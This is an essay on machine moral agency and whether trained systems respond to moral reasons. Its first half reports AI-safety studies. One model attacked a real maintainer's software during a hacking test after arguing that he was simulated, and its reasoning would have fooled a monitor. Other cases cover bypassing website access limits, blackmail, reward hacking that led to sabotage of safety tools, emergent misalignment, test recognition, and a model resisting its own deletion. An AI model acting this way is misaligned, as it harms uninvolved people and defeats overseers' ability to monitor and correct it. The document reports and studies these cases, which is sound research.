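The RoBERTa-based ban reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which doesn't match its results.) The immorality score fell in 22 games and rose in three, and two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the average fall.

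The player won less than 4% of the points with or without a filter, so the small loss of points is not very impressive. The experts' routes contain few unnecessary immoral acts, yet following them to the end gives an immorality score of 14.12. Some of those acts are presumably necessary to win, so a ban would make a skilled player lose many more points.

In both rows that use the students' markings, the player had the correct verdict on every act, but the penalty left ten times as much immorality as the ban. A player that learns to maximise points has a reason to accept a half-point penalty whenever an immoral act earns more than that. Even perfect verdicts can have a limited effect on conduct if the agent can weigh them against other goals.

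RoBERTa's filter was also weak because it judged the command without the scene, so it had no information about whose purse the player was taking. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the penalty method has the advantage of taking an act's consequences into account. RoBERTa had also done poorly on the hard cases in ETHICS.

These experiments and the later ones in which Delphi steered text-game characters are now dated. Today's agents, which write software and use the web, run on language models with far more moral knowledge than RoBERTa had. If such an agent behaves badly, a lack of such knowledge is a less likely explanation.

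### An attack on a real person's software

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs it took actions that went outside the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

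During the attack, the model's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this had been an ordinary mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation without internet access. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on when it resumes a long task. In up to 16 edits, they suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue its task in some runs and asked it about the attack in others.

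With about four of the 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model continued in only three of 25 runs. So the summary could influence what the model did, but an explicit order worked much better than the facts that would justify it. Three violations of a direct order are still worrying, although developers would normally put such an order in the model's instructions, not in a summary of its own work.

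Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others.

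### Bad arguments and unused judgement

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which wanting to finish a task influences conclusions about the facts. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

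Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. As it got further into the task, it also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, without any evidence for the change. In this case the model seems to have changed its judgment to fit what it was doing, whereas moral training is meant to make a model act on its judgment.

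The researchers also suggest that the training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A question such as "would this harm a real person?" resembles the moral questions on which developers train and test their models, while step 150 of a hacking exercise doesn't. The two explanations could both be true, and the researchers lacked the details of Anthropic's training they would need to choose between them.

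Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model with excellent moral judgement can still do wrong because nothing in the task prompts it to use that judgement.

The reruns were simulated, so a model that doubted the maintainer's existence was right. This is a serious problem for judging the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers left out of the comparison because it was too aware of the simulation. It is less serious for Mythos 5, which attacked a real person's project in the original incident. When Anthropic studied other incidents in September 2026, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use,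 where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common the behaviour was by running eight models through 100 new simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or fewer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried, but apparently for different reasons. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected attacks as harmful or outside the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attempt attacks if they became easier.

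Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. They also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether they act as people intend) far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better values, better recognition of tests, or both.

Invalid reasoning also makes monitors less effective. A monitor is a newer counterpart to the Jiminy Cricket filter that checks an agent's activity for signs of misconduct. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate. A verdict model that relies on the agent's description of the facts can give the right verdict on the act described while the agent does something quite different.

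Failures also happen outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

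### Bad conduct that spreads

Although a system's good verdicts can fail to carry over to its conduct, training it on one kind of conduct can change how it acts in other areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots, which means they trained finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples, in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

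A control experiment showed that flawed code wasn't enough to produce the effect. The code was equally flawed, but the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect did not appear. In these examples the assistant was helping a student, while in the original ones it was deceiving someone, so the models evidently learned more than a way of writing code.

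Harmful fine-tuning on a narrow task doesn't affect all of a model's other answers equally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the fine-tuning, helped to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also changed this activity in ways that overlapped to a moderate or high degree between the training prompts and the test prompts, which suggests that training on a narrow task alters something the model also uses for other tasks. None of the training schedules they tried produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better in general.

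Developers can cause this kind of spread by accident. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that a model trained on coding tasks used in developing Claude went on to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. The model was experimental and not available to the public. The article's headline figure is that it hid dangerous intent 70% of the time, but a newspaper headline is a poor guide to exactly what the researchers counted.

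### Demonstrations, reasons and good conduct

If a few thousand bad examples can make a model worse at everything, good examples might improve it just as broadly. Anthropic tested this on scenarios that give a model an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the May 2026 study, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases before the training. Training on good responses alone reduced this to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included reduced it to 3%.

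Another of the study's training sets consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It contained no demonstrations of an agent resisting temptation. Three million tokens (words and parts of words) of this advice improved the model's behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test scenarios. This is some of the best evidence that moral judgement can carry over to behaviour, since the model learned to advise other people and then behaved better itself. But the training data was reasoned advice about hard cases, which contains much more information than labels alone.

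Anthropic also reports that training on examples close to the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving the model on checks that the training hadn't targeted. This leaves a developer who relies on the test worse off, because the problem remains and the test no longer detects it. Training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow did improve alignment, though this material looked nothing like the tests.

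These experiments don't establish whether bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour. The chatbots trained on bad examples already behaved well most of the time, so a general change for the worse was easy to see. Good examples have less room to produce a visible improvement. The experiments also used different models and measures.

Claude models have improved on a test of whether they resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, and according to the summary of *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has avoided it completely. Two months after Anthropic published that result, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. A perfect score on one kind of temptation is limited evidence of how a model will respond to another, and a model may also do well partly because it recognises a well-known test.

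### The same demonstrations with different reasons

A separate experiment tested the effect of reasons more directly. Researchers first gave two models documents explaining preferences about cheese, with a different underlying value for each model. They then gave both models identical demonstrations of such preferences. Anthropic reports that the models went on to apply their different values to subjects the demonstrations did not cover, such as art, transport and political opinions.

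Suppose two models are trained on the same demonstrations, all of which favour cheese that is both cheap and local. One is also trained on documents saying that its preferences come from thrift, and the other on documents saying that they come from loyalty to local producers. When asked about transport, the first might recommend the cheapest bus and the second a car from the nearby factory. The demonstrations fit both values equally well, so the difference comes from the documents.

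According to The Decoder, a technology news site, reasons had this effect only if the documents presented the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value. Explained values also generalised better than lists of rules. Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that a safety rule requires it to prevent. This resembles the one-sided arguments that Mythos 5 produced about the maintainer. Vague ideals didn't work well either, and concrete guidance was more effective than telling a model to behave like an ethical human.

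The researchers studied only one form of misconduct, and they didn't test whether the lessons persist through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The missing test matters because Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for completing tasks encouraged Mythos 5's bad arguments, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. It argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

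The hypothetical hospital could try this with little extra work, because the committee's files contain its reasons as well as its rulings. If the committee wrote that a signed refusal counts because it is the best available evidence of what a silent patient wants, a model trained on those files would have some basis for treating the brain implant's "yes" as a reason to ask the patient again.

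## Whether copying human verdicts is responding to moral reasons

Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation, the hospital's AI adviser labels operating "impermissible", and the surgeon cancels it. The adviser's verdict and the surgeon's conduct are both right. The patient's refusal is a moral reason against operating, but the adviser may not have responded to that reason. Its developer trained it to reproduce a committee's rulings, and several philosophers argue that a system can reproduce people's verdicts without responding to the reasons behind them.

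### Moral judgement and rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons, which attack targets without direct human control. One of their objections would apply to any machine that makes moral decisions. John Danaher sets it out in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), in roughly these steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
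2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Premise 1 relies on the fact that computers follow step-by-step instructions. For premise 2, Purves and his co-authors cite philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases, and Jonathan Dancy, the particularist whose views Guarini discussed when writing about his small network. They take no position on what moral judgement requires instead of rules, but they mention several candidates, including practical wisdom and consciousness, and think a programmed machine could have none of them.

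Danaher replies that machine learning may get around premise 1, because the system infers its own principles from sample cases.

This reply only partly succeeds, because a trained network is still a set of instructions that a person could in principle carry out on paper. Nobody has to write the rules when a system learns from cases, but the finished system still follows rules.

Whether that matters depends on what counts as a rule. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Zacharus Gudmunsen, 2023) quotes a definition from Purves and his co-authors, on which morality is codifiable if universal rules could capture the true moral theory and a morally uneducated person could apply them competently in any situation. If "rules" means principles that someone could read and follow, premise 2 is plausible but premise 1 is false, because a billion weights are not principles of that kind. If "rules" means any procedure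 a computer can carry out, premise 1 is true but premise 2 loses most of its support. McDowell and Dancy were writing about principles people might state, such as a rule about promises, and gave no reason to think that no computation, however large, could match good human judgement. Danaher also mentions that a computer might simulate a whole human brain. If that worked, human judgement itself would be codifiable in this broad sense.

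The words "in any situation" also set a very high standard. People get some cases wrong and still exercise moral judgement, so a machine shouldn't have to be infallible either.

Purves and his co-authors also object that a machine which always did the right thing would still not do it for the right reasons. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Critics of the objection would choose the weapon. They may be right about which to use, but the weapon could be safer than the soldier without responding to any moral reasons.

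### Graff on examples and upbringing

Joris Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, accepts that neural networks are more flexible than written rules, but objects to how they learn. Graff's central concept is moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally and in what way. People acquire it through practice and can't put all of it into words, much as a jazz musician can't write down how to improvise. The argument goes roughly like this:

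1. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many different ways of judging new cases.
2. People mostly judge new cases in similar ways because they share what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes a common biology and upbringing.
3. A system trained on labelled cases does not share that form of life.
4. Therefore its success on past cases is not enough to show that it will judge new ones well.

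The eight hospital rulings that fitted two rules illustrate premise 1. The example of a boy who hits his sister supports premises 2 and 3. His parents call the act "wrong", but they also point to her tears, ask how he would feel, and use a tone of voice that he already understands, none of which a label contains.

Graff imagines a healthcare robot that has learned from examples to intervene when a forgetful patient orders food containing gluten, which is dangerous for him. A person would understand that the purpose is to protect his health, but the robot may only have learned to react to anything that looks like bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops him from buying that too.

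Graff allows that a trained system might do the right thing as often as a good person, but thinks nobody could reliably predict this. One reply is that more data will help, as it did in image recognition. Graff answers that moral situations are harder than images to turn into training examples, because shared memories and tone of voice can matter. New technology also keeps producing situations that no past example covers, as the brain implant did in the invented hospital.

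Another reply is that people make moral mistakes too. Graff answers that people can correct each other. A friend can point out what someone overlooked and tell from that person's reaction whether they have understood. When a trained system makes a mistake, its developer can only add more examples and hope they correct it.

The argument is persuasive about the hospital's adviser, which learned from two labels and can't discuss its verdicts, but less so about today's large language models. Before any moral training, they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, full of apologies, rebukes and explanations of why something was cruel. This gives a model far more information than a label does, though reading about a form of life isn't the same as sharing it. A user can also ask a chatbot to consider the patient's point of view, and it will often revise its answer.

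A chatbot's revised answer may not be a sign of understanding. In Kim and Flanigan's tests, some chatbots also abandoned correct answers after being told only that experts or most people disagreed. The signs people normally use to judge each other's moral competence are therefore less reliable for chatbots.

Premise 1 applies to people too, since a child's good behaviour so far is logically consistent with any behaviour tomorrow. A shared upbringing is evidence about what someone will do next, but so are controlled tests. Testing the robot with two loaves that look the same, only one of which contains gluten, would expose its mistake before anyone bought it. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) also rejects Graff's view that machines face such a strong barrier to moral sensitivity, claiming only that existing systems lack it.

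### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen tries to show that a machine could respond to moral reasons just by copying people. In a thought experiment set in the distant future, engineers collect records of human moral decisions made over hundreds of years. Each record, or "snapshot", describes the facts of a decision, including its context, the relationships between the people involved and the role of the person who decided. The snapshots cover almost any circumstance.

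The Moral Decision Machine gathers facts about its situation from sensors, internet searches and its memory. It then searches the database for a situation that matches in every relevant respect, and does exactly what the human did there. If the situation changes significantly, it searches again.

In one of Gudmunsen's examples, the machine negotiates with a hostage-taker. It registers the number of hostages, the three entrances to the building, the hostage-taker's history and the time of night, and finds a past siege that was the same in all relevant ways. It then talks, explains itself and gives instructions as the human negotiator did. Gudmunsen's case for saying that it responds to moral reasons amounts to this:

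1. The facts of a situation determine its moral reasons, so two situations with the same relevant facts contain the same reasons.
2. The human in the snapshot responded to the moral reasons in her situation.
3. The machine finds a situation with the same relevant facts and does what she did.
4. Therefore the machine responds to the same moral reasons.

Premise 1 is a widely accepted version of what philosophers call supervenience. If it is wrong to lie to one patient and permissible to lie to another, something else about the two cases must differ.

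If the argument works, it is a problem for Purves and his co-authors, because the machine needs no list of moral principles. Either its copying counts as moral judgement, or an agent can respond to moral reasons without moral judgement. One might object that the database is a huge moral code, since anyone could look up a situation and follow the recorded verdict. Gudmunsen can answer that the machine only has to do about as well as an average person, whereas a true moral code would have to be right every time.

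Gudmunsen considers eight objections, and three of them matter most for trained systems.

The machine could act inconsistently. Suppose the first snapshot comes from a very cautious negotiator. The hostage-taker refuses to surrender, so the machine searches again and matches the situation to an aggressive negotiator who storms the building. A person rarely changes character like this during a siege. Gudmunsen accepts that the machine might seem erratic, but thinks it would rarely seem incompetent, because most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons. That reply is less reassuring when an action makes sense only as part of a plan. Storming a building may be reasonable after an hour spent preparing for it but reckless after an hour spent building trust.

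Critics may say that the judgement belongs to the people whose snapshots are in the machine's database. Gudmunsen replies that someone who uses a calculator still acts on her own reasons, and that the database is as much a part of the machine as a brain is part of a person. But a person with a calculator has some idea why she needs the sum, while Gudmunsen concedes that the machine might not be able to express, identify or understand the reasons it acts on. The machine's conduct varies with the moral reasons, which counts as responding to them unless responding also requires recognising them.

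No two situations are exactly alike, so a new situation will never match a labelled case exactly. Gudmunsen replies that they only have to be alike in the relevant respects. The engineers would adjust how close a match has to be until most people agreed that matching cases had no morally important differences.

That reply is a large concession, because moral sensitivity consists of deciding which differences matter. In the ventilator case, a search that ignored the implant would match the patient with people who had signed refusals and could no longer communicate, while one that counted the implant as a way of speaking would match her with people who had changed their minds. The two searches could lead to opposite actions from the same database. The engineers would have to choose between them, and so would make part of the moral judgment themselves. Guarini's network had a similar problem,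 since a different measure of distance could have changed which cases counted as alike.

Premise 2 also has a gap. A negotiator might save the hostages only because she wants a promotion. The snapshot records what she did and the surrounding facts but not her motive, so the machine would copy her without being able to distinguish her from someone who cared about the hostages. At best, then, the machine inherits whatever reasons the humans had.

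Gudmunsen cites image recognition and language models as evidence that programs can quickly search large databases for a match, but a trained network calculates its answer from its weights and doesn't look up stored cases. The Moral Decision Machine is closer to the printed table of committee rulings than to Delphi or the hospital's adviser, which have to produce verdicts on cases nobody has decided.

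### Eleanor and moral deference

Gudmunsen still denies that the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent, because it depends on moral deference. Moral deference means accepting someone else's moral judgement without weighing the reasons oneself. The standard example comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her.

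Many people feel that Eleanor does something slightly wrong in taking her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, although they wouldn't mind if she took her friend's word for the time of a train. Philosophers explain this in several ways. Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which requires a grasp of how moral reasons support a conclusion. If Eleanor has learned only that eating meat is wrong, she might not realise that this includes chicken. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argue that acting on deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, the kind that deserves credit.

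McGrath also points out that it is hard to identify someone with better moral judgement than one's own. Paulina Sliwa makes a similar point but is more willing to defend relying on moral testimony. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think the trouble with relying on it is that beliefs adopted from someone else don't express the believer's own character and values.

Some think there is little to explain. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on someone's word is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad, since Eleanor wouldn't understand the issue any better if she ignored a reliable friend.

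Gudmunsen builds on the idea that deference keeps a person from living by her own values:

1. The machine treats a human's decision as settling what to do, which is moral deference.
2. Moral deference undermines autonomy.
3. An agent that lacks autonomy is not responsible for what it does.
4. A moral agent must be responsible for what it does.
5. Therefore the machine is not a moral agent.

Gudmunsen uses "autonomy" to mean governing oneself by one's own values. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without an operator, even if it doesn't govern itself by values of its own.

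One objection to premise 1 is that the people in the snapshots never meant to advise anyone. Gudmunsen answers that deference depends on the person who defers, and that someone can defer to a gesture or a demonstration. But Eleanor defers by declining to use her own judgement, and the machine has none to set aside.

This difference also affects whether deference removes responsibility. If Eleanor's friend had told her that stealing from shops was fine, and Eleanor had then stolen something, people would blame her because she could have thought about it and didn't. So deferring doesn't remove responsibility in her case. The machine may well not be responsible, but its inability to do anything except copy explains this better than its deference does.

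Gudmunsen also argues that the machine's deference would be harmless on Hills's account, because the machine responds to moral reasons and therefore has moral understanding. This conflicts with the earlier concession that the machine may not understand the reasons at all. If it doesn't, it has Eleanor's problem in an extreme form.

Gudmunsen suggests, more tentatively, that many real systems defer too, including those that learn from labels or from other data produced by humans. This description fits training, where the label always counts as correct, better than it fits verdicts on new cases. When the adviser labels withholding the ventilator "permissible", it isn't repeating anyone's decision, because the committee never considered such a case. Similarly, a woman who learned her morals from her parents isn't deferring to them when she judges something they never mentioned. Gudmunsen also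 raises the possibility that any designed machine defers to its designers, which makes the issue where an agent's values come from.

The doctor resembles Eleanor more than the adviser does. If the doctor withholds the ventilator only because the screen shows "permissible", she is deferring on a question she could have considered on her own. She is also worse off than Eleanor, who could at least have asked her friend why.

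### The man who doesn't tell the sexist joke

Developers train most chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. Semler argues that a chatbot trained in this way may act in accordance with moral reasons but doesn't act for them, and compares it to a man who decides not to tell a sexist joke. He doesn't think the joke is wrong. He knows that the women in the room would stop talking to him. The man has a reason to keep quiet, but it isn't a moral one. In numbered form, Semler's argument is roughly:

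1. Training on human ratings makes a chatbot produce answers that people are likely to rate highly.
2. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would give sexist answers.
3. Therefore, when it avoids a sexist answer, its reason is that people would rate that answer poorly.
4. That is not a moral reason.
5. Therefore the chatbot does not act for moral reasons.

Semler doubts that current systems have reasons, because she thinks they lack beliefs and desires. For the sake of argument, she considers the philosopher Patrick Butlin's more generous view that some systems trained by reinforcement learning act for reasons. These systems predict the consequences of each available action and choose the one with the highest predicted reward over time. Semler says that training on human ratings is of this type, but the usual version isn't, because its reward model only scores finished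 answers and doesn't predict their consequences. Her main argument doesn't depend on this classification.

The argument also applies to systems trained on verdicts. Training rewarded Delphi for matching its crowdworkers and the adviser for matching the committee. If the committee had approved of operating on patients against their will, the adviser would label that "permissible".

Semler separates responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing morally relevant features, recognising them as moral reasons, and changing one's behaviour because of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people has a trace of the first ability, since a person's presence is morally relevant, though it steers around table legs in the same way. Semler thinks chatbots are better at noticing such features, and sometimes refuse a harmful request without being prompted to consider its ethics,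 but that they fail mainly at recognising moral reasons as moral.

### Children, praise and blame

Children also learn right and wrong partly from praise and scolding. If learning this way ruled out responding to moral reasons, few adults would respond to them either.

Semler answers that children gradually become able to reflect critically on moral principles, while systems trained on patterns and ratings don't seem able to. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what the learner can do after training rather than on its history of approval, so premise 2 proves less than it seemed to. A kind girl might have grown up cruel if her parents had praised cruelty, but it doesn't follow that she is now kind only to please them.

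A man who holds back a sexist joke only because his audience would disapprove would tell it to people who enjoy such jokes. A decent man would still keep quiet, even if he had learned his manners from strict parents. The way to test which man a trained chatbot resembles is to keep its weights fixed and change only what it is told about other people's opinions.

In Kim and Flanigan's experiment on user pressure, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, behaved much like the man. It gave up most of its correct moral answers, though many of those answers may have been guesses.

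Newer models are better at stating and criticising moral considerations than those available when Semler was writing in January 2025, but the kind of reflection she has in mind must also affect what the agent does. Claude Mythos 5 could answer that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out.

Two other models in that study by Järviniemi and colleagues resemble the decent man and the man who wants to keep his company. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked outsiders, but Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attacks themselves, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Their actions alone would show no difference. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but here it suggests that good conduct can have different sources in two systems that learned from human feedback.

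### What training rewards and what a system represents

The step from premise 1 to premise 3 in Semler's argument works only if whatever training rewards becomes the trained system's reason. Guarini's network is a counterexample. Training moved its outputs towards Guarini's labels, but its verdicts depended on inputs that described killing, letting die, motives and consequences. Those inputs contained nothing about Guarini or anyone's approval, and no part of the network represented him, so it would be strange to say that it classified revenge killings as impermissible in order to please him.

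A chatbot is a harder case, because human writing contains a great deal about what people like and dislike. A language model can represent both the fact that an answer is insulting and the fact that people would object to it. Relying on either fact could earn the same high ratings in training. But if raters regularly missed a subtle insult, a model that relied on the insult itself would still avoid such answers, while one that relied on the raters' reactions would not. Semler may be right about particular chatbots, but someone would have to examine them to find out, because their training is consistent with either description.

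Anthropic's experiment with cheese preferences supports the same point. Two models trained on identical demonstrations ended up with different values, so the behavior rewarded in the demonstrations didn't determine what each model learned.

Studies of models' internal workings don't yet settle whether a model is responding to harm or to people's disapproval of it. Liga and colleagues, for example, compared comforting a crying child with mocking one. Mocking the child both hurts the child and attracts disapproval, so a pair like this can't show which of the two a model is using.

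It is also unclear how much recognition is needed to respond to a moral reason. Semler says that a system must recognise moral reasons as moral, but also, following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, that moral agents track the features that make an act right. The second requirement is easier to meet. Someone who pulls a toddler out of a pond because he is drowning is responding to a moral reason, even if she doesn't think of it as moral. A system whose verdicts depended on the harm itself would do part of what she does. To meet the first requirement, it would also have to classify the harm as a moral matter and give it weight for that reason, which takes a capacity that the models Liga and colleagues studied have only weakly.

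Semler doesn't think it is impossible for machines to act from morality. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she begins by supposing that developers have built systems that do, and asks how they would still differ from people.

If the adviser reads free text, the hospital could run a small version of the test on it. The hospital could take the case of a competent patient who refuses an operation and add that the committee's chair would approve of operating, which doesn't change what the patient wants. If the verdict switched to "permissible", the adviser would be relying on the committee's approval. If the verdict changed only when the patient consented, the adviser would be relying on her refusal.

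## What else moral agency may require

If the hospital ran this test and the adviser's verdict changed only when the patient's answer did, the adviser would be responding to one moral reason, in a thin sense. Few philosophers would call it a moral agent on that basis alone. Many also require beliefs and intentions, an understanding of why acts are wrong, consciousness, or commitments that the agent regards as its own. A few think that a system's behaviour can be enough to make it a moral agent.

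### Doing wrong and being answerable for it

Part of this disagreement comes from using "moral agent" to mean two things. Semler calls a being a deontic moral agent if its acts can be morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent if people can also hold it accountable for them. Not every deontic moral agent is a responsible one.

Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and kills animals, and eventually a person, without meaning to. He has done something wrong, and half knows it, but he isn't fully answerable for it. According to Semler, children are in the same position. When a girl punches a classmate, adults call it wrong, and not only to teach her, since people say the same about children they will never meet.

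According to Semler, a deontic moral agent must be able to act intentionally and have some moral concepts. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but it has no concept of wrongness. A responsible moral agent must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

A critic might say that Lennie and the girl are the same kind of agent as most adults, only less responsible. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but whether an act can be morally wrong does not. A man who steals a colleague's dog because someone has threatened him has still done wrong, even if nobody should blame him. This example shows that a particular act can be wrong without the agent being to blame. It doesn't show that some beings can do wrong and never be to blame, though Lennie's case makes that plausible.

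### Behaviour at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders also separate wrongdoing from responsibility, but their agents need no mental states or free will. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing it. At that level, an agent must have three properties:

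- Interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on what the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Animals and organisations, as well as software, can qualify as moral agents.

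Over a single evening, the hospital's adviser is interactive, because the screen changes when a doctor types in a case. It lacks the other two properties, because it does nothing until someone types and its weights stay fixed. Suppose the software company has set up a program that retrains the adviser every month on the committee's new rulings. Over a year, the adviser and the retraining program together also change without a doctor's prompting and revise their own rules, so they have all three properties.

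Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. This makes disputes about agency hard to settle. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

Semler objects that no amount of morally significant behaviour makes something a moral agent if it has no mental states. A patch of ice, for example, can injure a pedestrian without doing anything wrong. The ice is a poor counterexample to Floridi and Sanders because it can't revise its own rules, but a retrained spam filter that deletes an urgent message could replace it. Floridi and Sanders's own example of an agent without responsibility is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother unknowingly. Semler points out that Oedipus was probably capable of responsibility, so his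 ignorance only excuses him in this instance. He therefore differs from a spam filter, which has no capacity for responsibility.

The threshold also gives "evil" an unusual meaning. METHAD, the clinical program whose advice leaned towards treating competent patients against their will, would count as evil under any threshold that forbids such advice, and as good once its designers had fixed it. A hospital could use such a threshold to monitor a program for harm, but not to determine whether the program was to blame.

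In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) also judges systems by their behaviour, but he assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks when a system that simulates moral agency is good enough to use. His ten criteria are moral concordance (agreement with widely accepted norms), context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. A system can satisfy partial transparency with reasons it constructs after the decision, provided they are intelligible and morally sound.

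The adviser might do well on moral concordance in familiar cases, and its developer can correct it by retraining. It fails partial transparency because it gives no reasons, and it cannot suggest a third option, such as asking the patient again. A chatbot would do better on both. Brophy illustrates his criteria with ChatGPT-4o deciding what a self-driving bus should do. Newer models write better justifications, but Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software shows that a system can give good moral answers and still behave badly during a long task. Evaluators who apply the criteria would therefore have to examine a system's conduct as well as its text.

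### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Semler argues that existing AI systems are not agents because they have no mental states, and she tests this against two theories of what mental states are.

Interpretivists hold that a being has beliefs and desires if having them would explain its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of explaining behaviour. People explain a volcano by physics, an alarm clock by what its makers designed it to do, and a shopper who buys avocados by her intention to make guacamole. People can describe almost anything as having intentions, including the alarm clock, so interpretivists need a stricter test.

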